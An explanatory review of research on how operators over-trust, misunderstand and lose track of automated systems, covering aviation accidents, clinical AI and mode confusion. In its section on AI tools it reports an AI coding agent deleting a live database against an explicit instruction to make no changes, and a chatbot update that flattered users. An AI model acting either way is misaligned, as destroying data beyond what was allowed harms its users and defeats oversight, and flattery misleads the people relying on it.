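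The account explains why expertise gives so little protection. An expert knows more about air traffic than a student does, but she has no more attention to divide, and she has seen the tool turn out right more often. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), reviewing the problem in healthcare, describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness", and this kind of learning builds up with experience. Simple practice fails for the same reason, since checking achieves nothing during practice with a tool that works properly.

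Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after a lesson about this error, although they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore slightly too strong.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that most of this research had no standard for how often a good operator would check, which a researcher needs before calling an operator complacent. Someone with three tasks cannot watch all of them at once, so even a perfect operator will sometimes be looking at the fuel tanks when a gauge goes into the red. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency by itself. Reduced checking is a fault only when it falls below the best possible rate, and an operator can also err by checking too much.

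*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a more recent commentary, supports the premise with a different argument. It draws on work in psychology and neuroscience to argue that perfect vigilance is impossible, which means that every operator will break a rule requiring it.

A simple rule gives the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. An operator should check an output when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the check, including whatever she neglects while making it.

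Suppose the tool passes a pair of aircraft as safe and the controller can verify this in ten seconds. Count those ten seconds as a loss of 1 unit. Suppose a check finds four errors in five, so d is 0.8. Other safeguards, such as onboard collision-avoidance equipment, catch most conflicts that a controller misses, so put the average loss from a missed conflict at 5,000 units. If the tool wrongly passes one pair in 1,000, a check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 4 units, and she should check every pair. If it wrongly passes one pair in 20,000, a check prevents an average loss of 0.2 units, and she should spend the ten seconds elsewhere. Checking is worthwhile when the tool wrongly passes more than one pair in 4,000.

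Given these numbers, a controller who stops checking the better tool is doing her job well. But she will also miss nearly every conflict the tool misses, and an investigator who sees only the missed conflict may call her complacent.

The same calculation casts some doubt on the laboratory results. Skitka's aid gave 94 instructions, six of which were wrong, or about one in sixteen. If a look at the gauge always revealed the error, checking was worthwhile only when a wrong response was worse than the effort of looking sixteen times. The students took part for course credit, and Skitka describes no penalty for mistakes. Some of them may have reasonably judged that the joystick deserved their attention more. The pilots are harder to excuse this way, because shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake and the instruments were in front of them.

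*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In this model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. This is compatible with the rule because the two deal with different decisions. The controller above decides whether to verify one output that will stay on her screen. A person watching gauges has to catch a fault while it is showing, and if faults show for ten seconds, a look once a minute will miss most of them whether they are common or rare. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with steady, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, which one would not expect if they were becoming complacent.

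The rule's most serious gap is that p is an average, while errors tend to cluster in unusual situations. Suppose thunderstorms, when pilots leave their filed routes, affect one pair in a hundred but account for 80 per cent of the better tool's errors.

| Situation | Wrongly passed pairs | Value of a check that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool, all conditions | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| Better tool, all conditions | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2 |
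| Better tool, storms | 1 in 250 | 16 |
| Better tool, no storms | 1 in 99,000 | 0.04 |

A controller who knows only the average accuracy will never check the better tool. In a storm she should check every pair, even if the extra radio traffic makes each check take ten times the usual effort. But she has to know that the tool is less reliable in storms, and she can't learn that from months of good performance in clear weather.

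The formula also leaves out that checking is how the controller learns what p is. If a software update makes the tool worse, a controller who still checks one pair in fifty might notice, while one who checks none will find out from an incident. Her checks also probably become less likely to succeed if she rarely makes them, because judging whether two tracks will cross is a skill that needs practice. Finally, the controller bears c, which is ten seconds in a busy hour, while L falls mainly on the people in the aircraft.

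### Taking over after watching

Eventually a tool fails so obviously that the operator has to do its work herself. People take over a process more slowly or less well when they have been watching it than when they have been controlling it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 with a task in which people chose driving routes. An expert system (a program that applies rules written down from specialists) gave them different amounts of help, from none at all to making every decision. The system then broke down and everyone had to decide alone. People who had worked under full automation took longer over their first decision after the breakdown than people who had decided for themselves all along. When questioned about the situation, they knew the basic facts about as well as the others but did worse on what the facts meant. The loss was smaller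 under partial automation, where the person still took part in each choice.

This suggests that the problem goes beyond where people look. The participants had taken in much of the data but had not had to use it. A controller who decides to turn aircraft A has to work out where aircraft B will be, so she knows it afterwards. If she watches the tool resolve the conflict instead, she can see both aircraft's labels without working out where B will be.

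People who supervise self-driving vehicles now face this problem too. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe long stretches of routine in which attention wanders, followed by a hazard that suddenly demands a lot of attention. Their experiment doesn't test whether watching is worse than controlling, because all 18 participants only watched. It also relied on participants' ratings of their own awareness, which tracked confidence more closely than knowledge in a comparison the researchers cite.

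Designers face a trade-off if full automation leaves people worse prepared than partial automation. A tool's degree of automation rises as it takes over more of the work and later stages of it. A display that gathers aircraft positions has a low degree of automation. A tool that predicts conflicts has a higher degree, one that recommends a turn ranks above that, and one that sends the turn to the aircraft is near the top. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. As the degree rose, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a tool moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

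The idea that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails has become close to standard. It appears as one step in an argument in slides hosted by NASA.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this pattern would hold outside simple laboratory tasks. They studied licensed operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, where various parts of the plant's operation were automated to different degrees. In 2020 they reported that they had not found the expected trade-off, and concluded that designers of complex plants should not rely on it.

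Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied the same year that the study had not properly tested the claim. The trade-off is between what people gain when automation works and what they lose when it fails. If a higher degree of automation brings no clear gain in normal operation, there is no reason to expect a matching loss. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the subject in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that human-factors researchers think of failure too narrowly. In a typical experiment the tool gives a wrong answer or stops, but real automation can also do what its designers specified in a situation they did not foresee, or work properly while the crew misunderstands it.

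The critics of the nuclear study are right that finding no effect is weak evidence when the conditions for the effect may have been missing. But the 18 pooled experiments mostly involved one person, one tool and a fault planted by the researchers. A control-room crew has written procedures, colleagues and hundreds of other indicators, any of which may reveal a fault that the nearest operator missed. The trade-off is probably real where one operator depends on one tool, but nobody has yet shown how far it extends beyond that.

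### Ignoring a tool that is often wrong

An operator can also rely on a tool too little. In a 1997 article that the field still uses, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help). False alarms are a common cause of disuse.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are developing sepsis. A tool detects eight of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 990, producing 99 false alerts. Only eight of the 107 alerts nurses receive are real, or about one in thirteen. Designers could raise the alert threshold to reduce false alerts, but the tool would then miss more sepsis cases.

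By the rule above, a nurse should still respond to each alert, because missing a case is plainly worse than doing about thirteen examinations. But a nurse who has examined a dozen healthy patients in a row may well leave the thirteenth until later. Janhonen and colleagues add that a stream of alerts can tire clinicians further, and that clinicians may come to approve outputs as a formality.

False alarms and missed events affect people differently. In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is quiet. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both, although one would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed events to reduce reliance. People who had heard too many false alarms therefore got little benefit from the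 alarm.

Controllers at work have proved more robust than this suggests. Wickens and colleagues examined records of 495 conflict alerts from US air traffic control centres in 2009 and judged 45 per cent of them to be false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were real conflicts or that these controllers reacted more slowly. Often they had turned one of the aircraft before the alert appeared. They were still watching the traffic themselves and could tell a false alert from a real one. A controller who relied on the tool to find conflicts would have had more trouble doing so.

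### What professionals report and what they do

Much of the recent evidence from air traffic control is self-reported by controllers. In an article that allAfrica carried in August 2026, Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, describes her doctoral survey of controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, the UK, the rest of Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. They reported complacency, overreliance on automated systems, fading manual skills and a higher workload when the automation failed. They did not trust AI to do their work, yet none knew how their own operations already used it.

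The article does not give the number of respondents or any percentages for these answers. Hendrikse's research began from a rise in South African incidents, including a 69 per cent increase in general aviation accidents in 2021–2022. The rise is poor evidence about controllers' tools, because traffic was recovering from the pandemic then and general aviation consists largely of private and training flights.

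She found that most of the controllers said their systems did not work with one another and that they used unofficial workarounds, which had led to aircraft flying too close together. Some still preferred to write flight details on paper because typing slowed them down at busy times. As a result, a descent instruction that a controller gave by radio can be missing from the computer even if the controller was not complacent.

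Self-reports are a weak guide to complacency because people who have stopped checking something are unlikely to notice that they have stopped. Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised trial from 2023 in which clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI made them faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to misleading output. When interviewed afterwards, all of the clinicians denied having been misled. The controllers in Hendrikse's survey did admit to the problem, but neither group's answers show how often they checked.

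Studies that measure decisions show large effects among professionals. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced readers graded 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced graded 80 and 20 per cent correctly. Unlike among the airline pilots, expertise reduced the harm considerably, though it did not remove it.

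Language models have a similar effect on doctors. In a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan reported in 2025, 44 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That half scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the other half. In another recent experiment, nurses did better with correct AI predictions and worse with misleading ones. These studies measured what people decided, not how often they checked the advice, so they are strong evidence of automation bias but only indirect evidence of complacency.

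These studies also share a weakness with the older experiments: the tool is wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Participants who notice one bad error may become more careful for the rest of the session, which would make the measured effect too small. On the other hand, doctors may check more carefully when a real patient is at risk than when they read a written case, which would make the measured effect too large.

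A study of ordinary practice by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) avoids both difficulties. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and counted only examinations that doctors carried out without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

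We would expect that pattern if doctors used to the marks search less well without them, and it matches the fading skills that the controllers reported. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. The doctors also performed more colonoscopies in total after the tool arrived, so tiredness could explain part of the fall.

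## Why do operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

An operator can check a tool often and still be wrong about it because she misunderstands what it is set to do. Almost any machine with more than a few functions has modes, which are settings that determine how it behaves and responds to input. Mode confusion can come from a mistake about which mode is active or what that mode does.

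### From a remote control to a flight computer

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) begins with a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. Someone presses "VCR" and then "play" to watch a film. The phone rings, she presses "mute", and nothing happens, because in VCR mode the remote doesn't respond to television commands. She has to press "TV" first. The remote has no light or screen to show its mode, so she has to remember which mode button she pressed last.

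This mistake is harmless partly because nothing goes wrong until she presses a button, and she then finds out at once. With an airliner's automation, things can go wrong before the pilot does anything, and the pilot may not find out right away.

A flight management system can fly an airliner along a planned route from take-off to landing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the version in the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type the route, altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit with a small screen, or dial immediate targets into a separate panel, and then choose a mode for reaching those targets. They can change altitude in at least five ways.

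The automated system's mode changes when a pilot selects a new one, but it can also change when the aircraft reaches a target or the system intervenes to keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a pilot sets too steep a climb, the aircraft loses speed, and the system switches from holding the chosen climb rate to protecting the speed. The aircraft may then suddenly climb at a very different rate, even though nobody touched the controls at that moment.

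If an automated system changes mode while a pilot is talking on the radio, he may make an error of omission by failing to intervene when he should. The cockpit shows the current mode, but pilots mostly look at that display when they expect a change, so they easily miss unexpected ones. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, observes that as automation has taken over direct control of aircraft, wrong control actions have become less common and failures to intervene have become more common.

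Operators still take wrong actions. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. By Olson's account, the crew meant to enter a descent angle of three degrees, but the system was in a mode where the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, several times too steep. Sarter and Woods point out that on one modern aircraft pilots enter both angle and rate through the same display, where 2.5 degrees looks much like 2,500 feet a minute.

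An input can also change the mode indirectly. Another A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods explain that the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Normally he would also have had to pull a knob to start a descent with the engines at idle, but selecting the altitude was enough so close to the target. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

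Researchers call it an automation surprise when operators discover that a system has done something they did not expect, or has failed to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's movements, not the displays. A crew that notices only when the aircraft flies through its assigned altitude may have little time left to correct the problem.

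### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. Forty-five per cent of respondents agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Experience seems to help, because 67 per cent of those with at least 1,200 hours of airline flying on the type disagreed, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer hours. Because so few pilots replied, the sample may over-represent those who had had trouble.

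About sixty of the pilots' incident descriptions concerned the mode that manages climbs and descents automatically. In one, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, while its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded.

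Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers built the scenario around problems from the earlier reports. At quiet moments, they also asked the pilots what the system would do next.

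Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the results were very different in unusual situations.

| Probe | Full answer | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the take-off at 40 knots | Disconnect the autothrottle (which sets engine power) as well as pulling the levers back | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Predict the main mode indications during the take-off run | Name both of them | 15 of 20 (75%) |
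| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | On descending below 2,000 feet | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Leave the approach mode once it has locked on to the landing beams | Name all three methods | 17 of 20 (85%); seven knew none |
| Say what happens if the climb rate is too high | The system changes mode to protect the speed | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Say how the system holds speed in its two types of automatic descent | Explain each type | 11 of 20 (55%) and 12 of 20 (60%) |
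| Say what follows if the beam that guides the descent fails | Explain the effect above and below 1,500 feet | 46% above, 85% below |

(The percentages in the last row do not fit 20 pilots, but they do fit 13.)

During take-off, the autothrottle pushes the levers towards take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. It then enters a "hold" mode and leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. Pilots need to know this because, if they pull the levers back at 40 knots to stop the aircraft and let go without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers move forward again. In the take-off probe, some pilots could recite this sequence but did not use it when they had to abandon the take-off.

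With only 20 pilots in the sample, the 80 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent among similar pilots. Several probes also tested what pilots could explain, which is a stricter test than whether they can fly. A pilot who knows one reliable way out of the approach mode may never need the other two. But some of the failures were in what pilots did. Eight of the 20 engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. When the researchers switched off the descent beam, its indicator vanished from the display directly in front of the pilots, and some took several minutes to notice, though the researchers did not time this precisely.

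Many of the pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." In normal flying, pilots can use only a few familiar modes for years without finding out what they have misunderstood about the others.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found the same kind of gap in a later, larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation had surprised a crew, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam to the runway because its turn was too sharp, a problem that is the same for a pilot flying by hand, 83 per cent gave explanations that were all sound. About half could explain why an aircraft kept climbing after its pilot selected a new altitude during levelling-off. Only 21 per cent could explain why a properly programmed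 automatic descent missed its height restrictions, because the relevant calculations are hidden inside the computer. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted how well pilots explained the events.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's belief

Researchers can use surveys and simulators to detect operators' confusion after a machine is built. Asaf Degani and others have developed a way to look for its causes in the design.

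An analyst describes the machine as a set of states, a set of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. She describes the operator's belief about the machine the same way, with its own states and rule. She then starts both descriptions in matching states, gives them the same events, and records every pair of states they can reach together. A pair is a divergence if its two states differ on something the operator needs to know. A car's cruise control is simple enough to analyze this way by hand.

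| Level | State of the cruise control | Who controls speed | How the car gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | Driver switches it off, from any level |
| 2 | On | Driver | Driver switches it on |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Driver | Driver brakes at level 4 or 5 |
| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Driver, by pressing the accelerator | Driver accelerates at level 5 |
| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Cruise control | Driver presses "set" or "resume", or the car slows to the stored speed at level 4 |

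Only the last transition in the table happens without the driver doing anything at that moment, and it once surprised Degani. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control. His exit ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy junction. He took his foot off the accelerator, planning to coast.

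| Event | Machine | Driver's belief | What the driver expects next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "set" at 40 | Level 5 | Level 5 | Car holds 40 (correct) |
| Accelerates to 60 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Speed follows the pedal (correct) |
| Drives ten miles | Level 4 | Ordinary manual driving | Speed follows the pedal (correct) |
| Lifts his foot | Level 4 | Ordinary manual driving | Car slows down (correct until 40) |
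| Car slows to 40 | Level 5 | Ordinary manual driving | Car keeps slowing (wrong) |

The cruise control applied power, and the car sped into the junction, which was luckily empty. His belief had been false for miles, but the car behaved as he expected until its speed fell to 40. If he had touched the brake on the slope, the car would have gone to level 3 and would not have sped into the junction.

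Forgetting was only part of the problem, because the car's controls look the same at levels 2 and 4 and it had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. When the driver lifts his foot, the car keeps slowing at level 2, but at level 4 the cruise control takes over at the stored speed. Even a driver with a perfect diagram of the system could not tell from the controls which would happen. Andre and Degani deliberately assume that the driver has no memory of what he did earlier, which is a strict standard but a reasonable one for a setting that can stay inactive for ten miles.

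Larger systems have too many combinations of states to check by hand. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable combination. His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain had to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there, so he armed the function that makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that starts levelling off, which disarmed the function. When the captain adjusted his rate of climb a tenth of a second later, he cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing remained to stop the climb.

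Rushby's imagined pilot believes that once he has armed the function, the aircraft will level off unless he disarms it. The two descriptions diverge after three events.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Level-off function armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | Climb at a set rate | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the function | Climb at a set rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
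| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climb at a set rate | No | No | Yes |

The captain climbed past 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500, high enough to meet other traffic. The altitude-capture function had in fact armed, but he had unknowingly cancelled it. The display showed this only by removing the word "ALT" from one window.

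This method covers sequences of events that a test pilot might never try. Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied it to road vehicles in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* and found 52 transitions at which a system failed to make its internal state clear to the driver. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review the wider family of such methods in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*.

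The description of the operator is the weak point, because nobody can observe a pilot's beliefs directly. Rushby uses beliefs that a pilot could plausibly form from the training material, since he aims to find designs that make errors more likely, not to explain one person's thinking. This is a good reason to take any divergence between those beliefs and the system's behavior seriously. But the number of divergences doesn't show how often operators will encounter them, and finding none rules out divergences only for the beliefs tested. Rushby also did not claim that his rules matched the real autopilot.

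### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 carrying 307 people hit the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco, killing three passengers. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the pilots were landing by eye. Five miles out, they were well above that slope.

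According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, the captain selected a mode called flight level change at about 1,600 feet. This mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude the crew has set, which was 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into "hold", so it left them at idle and stopped controlling speed. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied twenty years earlier had failed to predict the same kind of mode.

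The aircraft was flying faster than its target speed of 137 knots when the captain pulled the levers back. It would have slowed in the same way whether or not the autothrottle was controlling speed, so at first nothing contradicted his belief that it was. He expected the autothrottle to add power at 137 knots, but it did not. Degani had the opposite surprise in the cruise-control incident, when the system acted at the stored speed and he had expected it to do nothing. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, and the crew began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away.

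None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the autothrottle's change to "hold", although the cockpit displayed it. The two pilots' displays each had a flight director, which draws guidance bars for the pilot to follow. If the crew had turned both flight directors off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed, which could have prevented the accident, but they left the instructor's on. A pilot would be very unlikely to work out during a landing that his protection against low speed depended on his colleague's guidance bars.

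According to the safety board, the complexity of these systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training contributed to the accident. The board had evidence that the problem was not limited to this crew, because a US government test pilot had encountered the same behaviour while testing the Boeing 787 in 2010 and had objected to it.

But mode confusion was only part of the explanation. The airspeed was displayed in front of both pilots throughout the approach, and checking it would have revealed the problem whatever they believed about the autothrottle. The board also blamed the crew's poor handling of the descent, inadequate monitoring of the speed, delay in abandoning the landing, and fatigue. The false belief probably contributed to the poor monitoring, since a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it.

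### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

When the speed readings no longer matched, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a different control law, Airbus's term for the rules that translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, meaning they meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Alternate law, which was now in effect, lacked this protection, so a pull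 on the stick that had been safe a minute earlier could now stall the aircraft.

The pilot flying pulled back, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Within half a minute of the disconnection, the other pilot had read the name of the new mode, "alternate law", aloud from the screen. It is unknown whether either pilot had in mind how the new mode changed the stick's effect. The BEA could only infer their beliefs from their actions and the voice recording, on which neither pilot mentions the stall warning.

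That warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, though the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, and the computers treat the sensors' readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The aircraft's nose was so high, and its forward speed so low, that the measured speed fell below that limit.

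| Situation | Speed reading | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft enters the stall | Above 60 knots | Sounds |
| Stall deepens | Below 60 knots | Stops |
| Pilot lowers the nose, which is the right action | Rises above 60 knots | Sounds again |
| Pilot raises the nose again | Falls below 60 knots | Stops again |

Anyone who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded the opposite of the truth. Silence could mean either that the wings were generating lift normally or that the computers had rejected the sensor readings, and the crew could not tell which from the warning alone. Andre and Degani found the same defect in the cruise control, where two states with different consequences look the same to the driver. The flight directors added to the difficulty because their bars repeatedly disappeared and came back, sometimes directing the pilot to raise the nose.

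The BEA attributed the accident to more than these features. The crew never carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed and had not trained for such a failure at high altitude. Valid speeds returned within about a minute of the first fault, but by then the pilots were in a situation they had largely created and did not understand. A clearer display of the control law might not have helped much, because they needed an explanation of what the aircraft was doing and had only seconds to find one.

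### Modes in AI tools

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as editing files or running commands. Many agents have several modes. A coding agent, for example, may have one mode in which it only writes a plan, another in which it asks before every change, and a third in which it makes changes without asking. The user types her requests into the same box in all three. If an earlier click gave the agent standing permission to make changes but she believes it will still ask first, she is wrong about its mode, and nothing contradicts her belief until the agent does something she would have refused.

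In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database after he told it to make no further changes without his permission. His instruction was text for a language model to interpret, and no setting in the software enforced it. In the terms of the formal method, he believed the agent was in a "frozen" state that the machine did not have. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, as well as a mode for planning without making changes.

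Some products also change mode without a command. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, an automatic switch sent each question either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. The switch failed for part of the release day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made the system seem much less capable. He promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Until then, a user could easily have blamed a poor answer on the question instead of the switch.

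An update can change a tool's behaviour while its name and screen stay the same. Aviation has a direct precedent that does not involve AI. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 of the reports concerned entries that the computer rejected because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and each required data in a different format. Some of these rejections contributed to aircraft missing their assigned altitudes. The pilots could see that the computer had rejected their entry, but a language model that has changed will usually still give a fluent answer, so its operator may not notice the change.

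Two companies have described such cases themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. It later admitted that it had not announced the change beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that faults in its systems had worsened some of its Claude models' answers for several weeks. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16 per cent of requests to one model in the worst hour. The company's tests had not detected the decline that users were reporting.

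These accounts show that an AI tool's behaviour can change without its users' knowledge, but not how often users hold a false belief about the tool's mode or how often such a belief causes harm. The comparison with pilots is therefore still supported mostly by argument rather than data. Researchers could test it much as Sarter and Woods did, by interrupting people who are working with an agent and asking what the agent may do next without their approval. They could also run Rushby's kind of search on an agent's permission settings, which have few enough states to list, though the language model itself has far too many states for this.

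The comparison is looser when a tool is used in conditions unlike those in its training data, because no setting changes. On Air France 447, the autopilot at least disconnected when its speed data became unreliable. A prediction tool without such a check keeps producing scores in the same format. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis-prediction tool at 24 US hospitals and found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent around the start of the Covid pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Some of the rise may have been justified, since many Covid patients were gravely ill. One hospital, at the University of Michigan, switched the alerts off because so many seemed spurious.

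In 2025 Tanmoy Sarkar Pias, Danfeng Yao and colleagues tested several machine-learning models on artificial cases with patient readings at dangerous levels. Models that predict death in hospital failed to recognise about two-thirds of the injuries in these cases. Such readings are rare in the data used to build the models, but they are the ones a nurse would most want to be warned about. The researchers tested only the models, so their study doesn't show how many nurses would notice that a reassuring score had become meaningless.

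## What happens when the tool supplies the interpretation?

A nurse who sees a high sepsis score still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. Some newer tools also write an explanation, for example that the patient is short of fluid and her heart rate should settle after a drip. A correct explanation saves the nurse time, but a wrong one gives the nurse a false belief and influences which facts he or she looks at next.

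### How people settle on an explanation

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the data/frame model of sense-making in research for the US Army. In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sense-making as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A person's frame guides what they look for, and what they find can lead them to change the frame.

Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* retells a case from this research. At 2.30 one afternoon, a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit noticed that a premature baby lay limp in her mother's arms. The monitor readings and blood pressure were normal, and that morning's laboratory results had been good, but the nurse knew how this baby usually behaved. At about 4 o'clock she found undigested food in the baby's stomach, and at first thought the feed had not settled because the mother had been holding her. By 5 o'clock the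 baby was grey and her breathing was pausing more often. The nurse knew that the baby was in trouble before laboratory tests confirmed an infection.

Her first frame was that the baby was doing well, and the undigested food fitted that frame as long as she had an innocent explanation for it. Once she suspected an infection, the limpness, the food and the colour all became signs of one illness. A sepsis tool that uses only vital signs and laboratory results would have had little evidence at 2.30, because nobody had entered the limpness.

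Sieck and colleagues divide sense-making into six activities. People usually form a first frame from one or two striking facts, called anchors, and use three or four at most. In the example used here, the controller has told aircraft B to descend, but its height readout has not changed. The table applies the six activities to this case.

| Activity | What the controller does | How a tool can help | How a tool can harm |
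|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a frame | Forms a first account, such as "the pilot is slow to start down" | Puts the radio record beside the height readout | Supplies an account before she has looked at either |
| Elaborating it | Looks for more data to fill the gaps | Fetches B's recent heights | Fetches only data that fit the account |
| Questioning it | Notices something that does not fit | Flags that B has stayed level for a minute | Leaves the misfit out of a summary |
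| Preserving it | Explains the misfit away | Shows how long the misfit has lasted | Offers an excuse, such as a delayed readout |
| Comparing frames | Tests one account against another | Suggests that another flight took the instruction | Presents one account as settled |
| Reframing | Adopts a new account and rereads the old data | Retrieves the call sign the pilot used in his reply | Has already discarded it |

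Preserving a frame is often sensible, because instruments do give false readings. The danger is fixation, which means keeping a frame after the evidence against it has become strong.

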